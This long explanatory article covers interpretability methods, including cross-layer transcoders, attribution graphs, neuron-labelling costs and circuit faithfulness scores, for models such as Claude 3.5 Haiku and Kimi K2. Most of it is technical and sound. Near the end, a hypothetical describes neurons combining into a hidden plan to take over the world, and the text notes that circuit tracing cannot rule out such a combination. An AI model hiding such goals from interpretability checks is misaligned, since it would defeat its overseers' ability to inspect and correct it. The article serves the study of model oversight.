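Suppose the output "Austin" gets 70% of its input from a "say Austin" feature and 30% directly from a "Texas" feature, and "say Austin" gets half of its input from "Texas". The total influence of "Texas" on the output is then $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$, more than twice its direct influence.

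The program keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the influence on the output, then does the same for edges with a threshold of 98%. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses thresholds of 80% and 95%. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and edges by a factor of about 500, which still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A person then sorts the remaining features by hand into groups with similar roles.

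### Data and storage

Training a dictionary on a larger model takes more data. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that a useful SAE needs tens of millions of tokens for smaller models but billions for K2. Goodfire collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of K2, on 3 billion tokens, which it estimates is roughly half of English Wikipedia. It saved the residual stream after a single layer. That is 7,168 numbers per token, so at two bytes per number the raw data would take up 43 TB. Compression reduced this to about 33 TB.

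The run would have taken nearly a year at 100 tokens a second, a speed that Goodfire describes as naive. The company instead modified an inference server, the software that runs a model at high speed for its users, and reached 14,000 tokens a second on each eight-GPU machine. At that speed, the run took six hours on ten machines, or a little under 500 GPU-hours.

Inference servers are fast partly because they rearrange the work to suit the hardware. They join tokens from unrelated prompts into one long list, cut long prompts into chunks, and split each layer's arithmetic over all eight GPUs. A GPU may therefore hold partial sums for fragments of several texts at once. Servers also record sequences of GPU operations in advance and replay them, which makes it awkward to insert a step that copies data out.

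Goodfire avoided most of this by choosing what to capture. It read the residual stream just after the GPUs had merged their partial results, so it didn't have to combine them itself. It gave the model only existing text, which a model can process in parallel instead of generating one token at a time. The prerecorded sequences mainly help with generation, so Goodfire didn't use them. It copied each activation to a spare buffer on the GPU, then to ordinary memory while the model kept running. A program then sorted the fragments back into their original texts and wrote them to disk.

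These figures are for one layer, but a circuit runs through the whole model. At 33 TB each, 61 layers come to about 2 petabytes. A CLT needs both the input and the output of every MLP, which might double that. The model wouldn't need to do any more computation, as Ameisen and colleagues point out for their own setup, but it would have to move far more data. At Goodfire's speed, one layer of K2 produces about 200 MB a second per machine before compression, so all 61 would produce about 12 GB a second.

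This storage can be reduced. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT on Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, using 300 million tokens. They cut its activations from about 20 TB to 4 TB, mainly by storing each number in one byte, though this rounding introduces an error of 12.5%. Another option is to store nothing and rerun the model whenever the trainer needs more data. However, Ameisen and colleagues got much worse results when they didn't shuffle the tokens. Data straight from the model arrives in the order of the text, so the trainer would need a large buffer to mix it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that partial shuffling would be enough.

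### How large does the dictionary get?

Suppose a model has $L$ layers and a residual stream of width $d$, and its CLT has $F$ features per layer. Features that read from the first layer need $L$ separate sets of output directions, those in the second need $L-1$, and so on. The decoders therefore hold

$$\frac{L(L+1)}{2}\,F\,d$$

weights. For K2, with 61 layers and 100,000 features in each, that is $1{,}891 \times 100{,}000 \times 7{,}168$, or about 1.4 trillion weights, compared with 1 trillion in the model. The encoders add only 44 billion. Ordinary transcoders with the same number of features would need 87 billion weights in all, about a sixteenth as many.

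| | GPT-2 small (Goodfire) | Llama-3.2-1B (Draye and colleagues) | Kimi K2 (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 16 | 61 |
| Width of residual stream | 768 | 2,048 | 7,168 |
| Features per layer | 49,152 | 65,536 | 100,000 |
| Features per layer ÷ width | 64 | 32 | 14 |
| CLT decoder weights | 2.9 billion | 18 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Decoder weights ÷ model's parameters | 24 | 15 | 1.4 |

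It is not unusual for a CLT to have more weights than its model, and the K2 dictionary is small relative to its model compared with the dictionaries for smaller models. It has 6.1 million features, while K2 has 47 million MLP neurons. If the superposition hypothesis is right, 6.1 million features will leave out most of the model's concepts. If the dictionary had 64 features for each dimension of the residual stream, as the GPT-2 dictionary does, its decoders would have 6.2 trillion weights.

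K2's experts add another difficulty, because a transcoder has to imitate the output of a whole MoE layer, which can change abruptly when a small change in the input alters the routing. How well a CLT can learn these abrupt changes is an open question.

### Training compute

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B on 1 billion tokens would take $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, or about 210 hours on one H100, a standard data-centre GPU, running at half its peak speed. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimate $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or 3,844 hours. The larger model has about four times the parameters but needs 18 times the compute, because the number of features and the amount of training data also grow.

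A common rule of thumb, six operations per weight per token, reproduces both of these estimates to within 6%, so it should give a fair estimate for K2. With 100,000 features per layer and Goodfire's 3 billion tokens, a CLT for K2 would take about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations, or 14,000 H100-hours. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and used about 16 billion training tokens. With the same numbers of features and tokens, a CLT for K2 would take around 370,000 H100-hours. At, say, $3 an hour, the two runs would cost about $42,000 and $1.1 million.

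These figures are rough and probably too low for most groups. Draye and colleagues needed 136 GPU-hours (17 hours on eight H100s) for Llama-3.2-1B, while the same arithmetic gives about 20 GPU-hours for a single pass over the data. Training also usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so 1.4 trillion weights need about 22 TB, or some 280 GPUs with 80 GB each.

However, most of the arithmetic is wasted, since it multiplies decoder weights by features that are zero. Ameisen and colleagues say that software that skips these multiplications could in principle cut the total by a factor of up to half the number of layers. Draye and colleagues have built such software, which switches on once few enough features are active. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) addresses the related problem of how to divide a transcoder's active features among the layers.

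Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) matched or outperformed per-layer transcoders given equal training compute, because they reached the same quality with fewer features. But their research model had 18 layers. The extra compute for each feature's decoder grows with depth, from a factor of about 9 in that model to 31 in K2, so the result might well be different for K2.

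The total is a lot of money for a university, but a company that trains trillion-parameter models can easily afford it, so the cost of compute alone doesn't explain why nobody has published a CLT for a model like K2.

### What the graphs showed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive published use of the method. It studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's small production model. Anthropic has not disclosed the model's parameter count.

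Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It might have memorised the sentence or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals. Both sets of features lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct edge from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route exists alongside a shortcut.

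The graph describes the CLT's version of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its account on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it gave answers that were not capitals. Haiku answered "Sacramento" when they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland.

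The Sacramento result is the most convincing, because the team had to predict a specific new answer. The rest of the evidence is a little weaker than it looks. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that, with attention frozen, suppressing a feature is almost certain to weaken the features it feeds directly. They also found that setting features to zero often didn't change an answer, so they had to set them to negative multiples of their normal values. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism.

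Other graphs showed things the team had not expected. Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one of which estimates the sum while another works out its last digit. When it writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" are sometimes active before the second line begins, although the team had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead.

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When a graph works, an experienced reader can see the main mechanism in under ten minutes and the overall picture in one or two hours, before any follow-up experiments. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that understanding the circuits takes "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words.

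On a model like K2, the bottleneck would be the time people need to read the graphs. Each graph covers one output token, so a 1,000-token answer has 1,000 graphs. At one to two hours per graph, one person would need six months to a year of full-time work to read them all, and most of the graphs would yield no clear explanation.

### What the graphs leave out

Because attribution graphs take attention patterns as given, they can show what a head moved from one token to another but not why it attended there. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but omitted the interesting part, how the model identified 1945 as correct. For the indirect-object sentence, an attribution graph would presumably run straight from "Mary" in the prompt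 to "Mary" in the output and leave out most of what Wang and colleagues discovered.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to add the missing part. Attention comes from matching queries with keys, so it depends on pairs of features, one from each token. This is difficult because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Draye and colleagues still froze attention in their 2026 library and list this as a limitation.

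The error nodes are the other large gap. They feed into other nodes, but nothing feeds into them and nobody can interpret them. With 10 million features, the CLT for the 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The CLT for Haiku had an error of 21.7%, even though it had three times as many features and almost three times as many active per token. Two models aren't enough to establish a trend, but they give no reason to think that the problem gets easier with size. Some prompts are also much worse than the average. When the team gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace why the model refused.

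A larger dictionary reduces the error but also tends to split concepts into narrower pieces. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. The features became less general as the CLT grew. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a model sometimes gives an answer because something has switched a feature off. In Haiku, for example, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and familiar names suppress them.

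### A test on a known circuit

Haiku's real mechanisms are unknown, so it is hard to tell how often the graphs are wrong. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests the method on GPT-2 small and the greater-than task, where Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) had already identified MLP neurons that produce much of the behavior. Those neurons suppress years before the start date in the prompt and promote later ones, and the cutoff changes with that date.

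Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens. With the CLT in place of the MLPs, token accuracy was 59%. Goodfire then built a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and studied the most influential features across about 100 start years.

The results matched the earlier account only in part. The strongest feature for the answer "18" responds to later dates in ordinary text, including one in Roman numerals. But in this task it promotes years above 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it would favour 62 even after 90. Another influential feature is active only when the war starts in year 11, which is more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. A third promotes small numbers, the opposite of what the task needs. A fourth promotes even numbers after odd ones and, in ordinary text, responds just before the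 second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

Goodfire concludes that CLTs find relevant features without the original study's laborious experiments, though the overall picture is less clean. It chose its features from a single prompt and suggests that averaging over many prompts might remove some of the clutter. But the model was small and the task depends heavily on MLPs, which should suit the method. If the features look messier than the neurons even here, some of the mess in larger models' graphs may come from the CLT.

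### Use since 2025

Other researchers now use these tools, mostly on small models. Anthropic released code for attribution graphs on open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, hosts replications by researchers from five organisations. When Draye and colleagues published their library in March 2026, they believed it was the first open-source code to train a CLT on a model with at least a billion parameters.

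Goodfire trained an SAE on its 33 TB of activations from Kimi K2 Thinking. It could change the model's written reasoning during generation by turning features up or down. Goodfire does not report the SAE's dictionary size or reconstruction error. In any case, features from a single layer can't show a circuit, because a circuit connects at least two layers.

Anthropic still uses features on its newer models, and the May 2026 edition of its *Circuits Updates*, which it presents as preliminary, examines features that seem alike but behave differently. Two CLT features both responded to the word "green" and promoted green-related words, but only one of them changed the model's answer to "What is the color of grass?" when suppressed. The other mattered for hexadecimal colour codes. The team then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the feature that mattered from groups of three to five lookalikes, using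 the standard descriptions, which give the text that activates a feature and the words it promotes. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.446. When it also saw which later features each candidate feeds into, it scored 0.355. The standard descriptions alone were therefore barely better than chance at showing what these features do.

Even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words, according to the June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. To reduce the amount of reading, the team averaged the residual stream over each whole turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the averaged features to be the more complete description of a turn 77% of the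 time. But they were less precise than ordinary features, with Sonnet picking the right turn out of ten 74% of the time from the averaged features and 95% from the ordinary ones.

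## Can the model's own neurons and AI research agents make the work cheaper?

An analyst who could read a model's own neurons directly would not need to train a dictionary, which for Kimi K2 might have 1.4 trillion weights, and would have no error nodes. For years most researchers thought this was hopeless because so many neurons looked polysemantic. In 2026, three groups published evidence that neurons in current models are easier to read than those researchers had thought.

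### Neurons against sparse autoencoders

Most current language models use gated neurons, which are slightly more complicated than GPT-2's. If $x$ is the vector entering the MLP, a gated neuron's activation is

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_g^\top x)\,(w_u^\top x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The first factor is a gate, which stays near zero when $w_g^\top x$ is well below zero. The second sets the strength and sign. The MLP then adds $h$ times a fixed vector to the residual stream. Since $h$ can be strongly positive or strongly negative, a neuron has two "poles", and different kinds of text may trigger each.

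Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked whether circuits of neurons have to be larger than circuits of SAE features. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters) on subject-verb agreement, where the model should continue "The athlete that the managers" with "like" and not "likes". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to score every node's effect on the gap between the two verbs' logits. They kept the highest-scoring nodes, set the rest to their average activations, and checked on 40 new pairs whether the gap remained. They also ablated only the circuit, which should eliminate the gap.

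Part of the result came from measuring activations at a different point in the MLP. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, which in this model is 4,096 numbers, each a weighted sum over all 14,336 neurons. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations before this sum, and the circuits shrank by a factor of about 100, though they were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits.

They closed the remaining gap by changing how they scored nodes. They had been using integrated gradients with ten backward passes, and switched to a method called RelP, which needs one. RelP freezes the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the $\sigma$ in each gate at their values from the original run. A neuron then reduces to a constant times a product of two linear terms, $g$ and $u$. Multiplying each term by its own gradient and adding up would count the product twice, since

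$$g\,\frac{\partial (gu)}{\partial g} + u\,\frac{\partial (gu)}{\partial u} = 2gu,$$

so RelP halves the gradients there. With these scores, about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons gave near-perfect results on both tests, roughly as few nodes as the SAE circuits needed.

Subject-verb agreement is an easy test, because the model only has to track whether the subject is singular or plural. The main comparison also left out cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues do not report running their gradient-based tracing on neurons instead of a CLT, so it isn't clear how much a CLT adds.

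The edges were also much less sparse than the nodes. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed around 100,000 edges to preserve 80% of the behaviour, which is too many for anyone to read in a diagram.

Arora and colleagues got a more readable result from the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Lindsey and colleagues had traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the search returned 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups as before, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

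The groups reappeared in a different model with different units, which is impressive. But the team chose the 23 neurons by hand, knowing which groups the earlier study had found, and left the other 234 out of the diagram.

If the method worked on K2, it would take very little compute. Tracing edges into 1,000 neurons would take about 1,000 backward passes, or 14 seconds for a 100-token prompt under the assumptions used earlier, and nothing would have to be trained beforehand. But Arora and colleagues tested it on models of up to 9 billion parameters, none of which had experts. In an MoE, researchers would have to decide how to handle the router. Freezing its choices would be easy, but the circuit would then leave out why the model used those experts.

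### Did the field misread polysemanticity?

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire makes a bolder claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026). He helped write the 2020 paper that introduced the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons, and he now thinks that he and his co-authors misread those examples.

One neuron may respond to several concepts because of superposition, which groups unrelated concepts more or less arbitrarily. Cammarata proposes an alternative he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one concept and extends to related ones. His example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might well call the neuron polysemantic.

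If superposition is right, a smaller network should mix more unrelated things in each neuron, whereas if Cammarata is right, its neurons should cover broader categories. He retrained improved versions of InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition model from 2014, over a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while in the larger ones separate neurons covered specific cars. He also says that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99–100%.

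That is good evidence about image models and the most direct test of the two theories in the essay. It is much weaker evidence about language models, where the possible concepts are far more varied.

Cammarata also reinterprets a famous InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, saying that both share a V shape. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, bullet trains' noses and pool-table corners also activate the neuron, and round shapes inhibit it. These other images support his explanation. Cats and cars alone would be weak evidence, because almost any two pictures have something in common and a link is easy to invent afterwards. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

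Even if every neuron represented only one feature, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the model. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a model in superposition represents more features than its activation space has dimensions, and that polysemantic neurons are only one possible result. K2's 47 million neurons all add their outputs to a residual stream of 7,168 dimensions, so even single-feature neurons must have overlapping output directions.

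### From 1.7% to 70%, and then to 90%

The most quoted figures for language models are harder to compare than they look. In 2023, when Cammarata was at OpenAI, his team could interpret 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, the Hindustan Times reports. The sample size isn't the problem, since the sampling error with 500 neurons is only about four percentage points either way.

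The two figures measure different things. The 1.7% matches the 5,203 neurons for which GPT-4 could write a short explanation that captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activations. To pass, the explanation has to predict how strongly the neuron fires across many pieces of text. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail this test badly. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on the one token in 10,000 that concerns the Titanic, and otherwise fluctuates around zero with a variance of 1. "The Titanic" describes its main meaning perfectly but explains only about 1% of the variance.

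Cammarata also had better tools this time, because modern AI systems were available. The jump therefore reflects both better tools and an easier criterion, and only running the 2023 test again with today's tools would separate the two effects.

Cammarata's figure of roughly 90% comes from preliminary audits of a different model, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. He estimates that this share of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the reactions to the essay on his blog thezvi, stresses that going from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement.

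Cammarata agrees that the exact percentage depends on choices such as how far to look into weak activations. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and an auditor has to decide whether all of these count as one thing. He says he kept a number in the essay mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

He also reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, and says that a companion paper will cover them in more detail. Goodfire published that paper on 10 November. The abstract gives results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an MoE with about one eightieth as many parameters as K3, but no figures for K3. So far, there is much less evidence that neurons are readable at a trillion parameters than that they are readable in the smaller models.

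### What the companion paper tested

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) first asked how much of a neuron's activity matters. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the model's experts on each run, the loss (the model's average error in predicting text) rose by 2.9%.

This helps Cammarata's case, because it gives a reason to judge neurons mainly by their strong activations. But the loss is an average, so it doesn't show how the damage is spread across tokens. If the original loss were 2, which is only a guess, the rise would be 0.058. That could come from slight damage on every token, or from one token in a hundred getting worse by 5.8, which would make the model about 330 times less likely to predict that token. Someone worried about rare, dangerous behaviour would want to know which of these had happened.

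Many neurons would also be left to interpret. K2 has about 1.1 million active neurons per token, so if the same share of activations could be removed, about 88,000 would remain, compared with about 235 active features per token in Anthropic's largest CLT. Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons were enough for one narrow behaviour, whereas these 88,000 would have to support everything the model does.

Next, Tigges and colleagues studied what neurons do inside circuits by tracing which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped the results into "modes", or distinct roles. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Exceptions included a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

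They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, which they tested in several ways.

- Given only the description, a judge model could tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, compared with random text. Random text makes this fairly easy. A description that just said "American places" would probably separate passages about Colorado from random ones, though it would be too broad. The accuracy would also mean less in practice, where most passages don't activate a given neuron. If the judge made errors equally often in both directions and one passage in a hundred activated the neuron, only about 16% of the passages it flagged would be correct.
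- A model also used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token, when the neuron was strongly active. Ablating the neuron damages the model's predictions, and putting the simulated values back recovered 73% of the damage that could be restored. That last condition matters. If the best possible simulation could restore only 80% of the damage, for example, 73% of that would be 58% of the total. Still, this is a harder test than detection, because the description has to capture roughly how strongly the neuron fires and not just when.
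- Finally, agents used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is perhaps the most convincing of the three, since a wrong description would be unlikely to lead to new text that works so well. It only tests the strong end of a neuron's range, however.

### Is "one main job" too loose?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher ...*.

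Cammarata replies that when a neuron seems to do unrelated jobs, it is usually because the tools have failed. One tool listed unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron because it looked only at the preceding text, so it didn't show that the neuron was often predicting the word "boat". In a frontier language model, another neuron fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on scrambled-looking strings in web addresses. When he translated the Bengali and decoded the strings, he found that they were "pr" words too.

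These are good examples, but Cammarata chose them, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. So it helps that people outside Goodfire have looked at the same question.

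In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written during a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" on a question about a password-cracking tool and on another about the Gospels, for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by what makes it fire. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

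This supports Cammarata, but it is a weaker claim than his, because a neuron that rarely does two unrelated things at the same moment could still do different things at different moments. The same example also shows a weakness in automated labels. This neuron's existing description covers only what activates it and doesn't mention John.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. An analyst who uses neurons to avoid training may therefore lose some accuracy, but not always.

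Another worry is the choice of text that researchers test neurons on. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an explanation is worth little unless it predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations better than reading the prompt would. It suggests testing neurons on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The agents used by Tigges and colleagues did write new text beyond the corpus, but they were looking for what they already expected to find, so they would miss a neuron's unexpected second role in a jailbreak.

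### Why labelled neurons are not yet a circuit

If every neuron in K2 had an accurate label, an analyst would know roughly what each one responds to, but would still have to work out which ones produce a given answer and how. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, which an analyst could not guess from either label. K2's 47 million neurons form about $10^{15}$ pairs, too many to check, and there are far more combinations of three or more.

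Circuit tracing deals with part of this problem because it finds the combinations that matter on a particular prompt, but it can't rule out a dangerous combination that no prompt has yet activated.

Neuron labels also leave out attention. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small consists entirely of attention heads, so a full set of neuron labels would miss nearly all of it. RelP doesn't help here, because it freezes attention patterns, as attribution graphs usually do. In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief technology officer Dan Balsam describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable but expects attention and the residual stream to need their own tools.

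Labelling errors also add up. If each label had an independent 95% chance of being right, all 23 labels in the Dallas diagram would be right only 31% of the time. Cammarata would object that they aren't independent. He compares the work to a crossword, in which every answer constrains its neighbours, and argues that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the part someone cares about. He may be right, but then the method would work best after somebody had labelled most of the model.

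### How much would it cost to label every neuron?

People can't label millions of neurons by hand, so AI systems have to do it. Arora and colleagues used labels from an earlier project that described all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. For each neuron, a language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions, and the project kept the one from which a second model best predicted the neuron's activations. Agents like those Tigges and colleagues used can also test a description and revise it.

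Collecting examples for each neuron should be the easy part. A program could run K2 over 3 billion tokens, as Goodfire did, and keep only the 100 strongest examples for each neuron. At eight bytes per example, for the activation and a pointer to the text, these would take up about 38 GB, compared with about 2 petabytes for the residual stream at every layer.

The labels themselves could be expensive. *Thinking in Silico* puts the price of an AI research agent at $1,000 a month. An agent that ran day and night and spent ten minutes on each neuron would label about 4,400 a month, at 23 cents each. The ten minutes is a guess, so the table also shows the cost if quicker labels were one cent each.

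| Model | MLP neurons | At 1 cent each | At 23 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 459 thousand | $4,600 | $105,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 47 million | $470,000 | $11 million |
| Kimi K3 | 254 million | $2.5 million | $58 million |

Labelling the two poles of each neuron separately could double these figures.

Dictionary features also need labels, but there may be fewer features than neurons. The hypothetical CLT for K2 with 6.1 million features would cost about $42,000 to train and, at 23 cents per feature, $1.4 million to label. Labelling K2's neurons at the same price would cost nearly eight times as much as training and labelling the CLT. Neurons may therefore not be the cheaper choice for a complete map, although they avoid a dictionary's reconstruction errors.

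Labelling neurons is much cheaper for someone who wants to understand a single answer, because an agent could label only the neurons in that answer's circuit. At 23 cents each, the 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit would cost about $60. A person or an agent then has to group the neurons and explain how they work together. Arora and colleagues say that even a reasonably complete neuron circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They have since built ADAG, an automated pipeline that describes attribution graphs, and say it addresses this problem "to a great extent".

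## How is a circuit scored, and why do the scores disagree?

A circuit, whether made of heads, features or neurons, is a claim about a model, and other researchers need a way to check it. Most scores derive from three criteria that Wang and colleagues proposed along with the indirect-object circuit.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ a circuit within it. $F(C)$ is the average task score with everything outside $C$ ablated. For the indirect-object task, the score is the logit gap between the two names.

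A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole model, which means that

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. GPT-2 small has an average gap of 3.56, and the circuit misses that by 0.46, or 13%. Wang and colleagues therefore put the circuit at 87% of the model's performance.

Faithfulness can't reveal a missing backup. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and either one is enough for the task. $C_1$ is then perfectly faithful, although it is only half of the mechanism. To catch this, Wang and colleagues remove the same set of parts $K$ from both the circuit and the model, and check that the two still agree. A circuit is complete if

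$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. In the example, taking $K = C_1$ leaves the circuit with nothing while the model still has $C_2$, so the difference is large.

The indirect-object circuit has 26 heads and therefore $2^{26}$, or 67 million, subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried only a sample. Random subsets and whole groups, such as the name movers, gave small differences. They then built subsets greedily, drawing ten heads at random at each step and adding the one that raised the difference most. The differences reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original gap (the match with the faithfulness score is a coincidence), so the circuit failed this test. One of the sets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Something outside the circuit clearly matters when sets like these are removed, but nobody has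 worked out what.

Minimality asks whether every part is needed. For each head $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The definition includes $K$ because a backup head looks useless until the heads it backs up are gone. When the team had already ablated three of the four S-inhibition heads, ablating the last one cut the gap from 1.01 to 0.24, a fall worth 22% of the model's original gap. For the weakest backup heads the fall was from 0.45 to 0.41, or about 1%. The bar is fairly low, since the researcher can pick whichever $K$ makes a head look most useful.

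Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit that had half as many heads and left out the backup and negative name movers. It was at least as faithful as the full circuit. The full circuit did better only on the completeness test, where removing random heads was enough to expose gaps in the simpler one.

The measures differ just as much in how much computation they need. Measuring the faithfulness of a circuit in Kimi K2 on 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens would take about seven seconds at the 14,000 tokens a second assumed earlier. A full completeness test is infeasible at any speed for a 257-neuron circuit like the one for Dallas, because it would have to cover around $2 \times 10^{77}$ subsets.

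### Putting the score on a scale

The figure of 87% treats a score of zero as total failure. That isn't always right, because a model with everything ablated may still do better or worse than zero. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, correct for this with the formula

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the average score and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with everything ablated. A result of 0 means that the circuit does no better than nothing, and 1 means that it matches the model. Arora and colleagues used the same formula for their neuron circuits.

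A faithfulness score can go above 1 or below 0. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which studied sentences whose grammar is ambiguous until the last few words, reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in a 70-million-parameter model and 0.07 for another in a larger model.

A circuit can overshoot like this when the parts left out mostly work against the answer. In GPT-2 small, for example, ablating the two negative name movers raised the indirect-object circuit's gap to 4.07, above the full model's 3.56.

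Researchers treat overshoot differently. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) defines faithfulness as

$$1 - \frac{|F(M) - F(C)|}{F(M)},$$

which subtracts no baseline and counts overshoot as an error. If the empty circuit scores zero, a circuit with 1.2 times the model's score gets 120% from the formula of Marks and colleagues and 80% from this one.

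The baseline also has to match the test. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) gets its baseline by ablating every attention head and every MLP neuron, but when it tests a circuit, it leaves all the heads and the neurons in the first 16 layers untouched. Even an empty circuit could then score above zero, because those components are still running.

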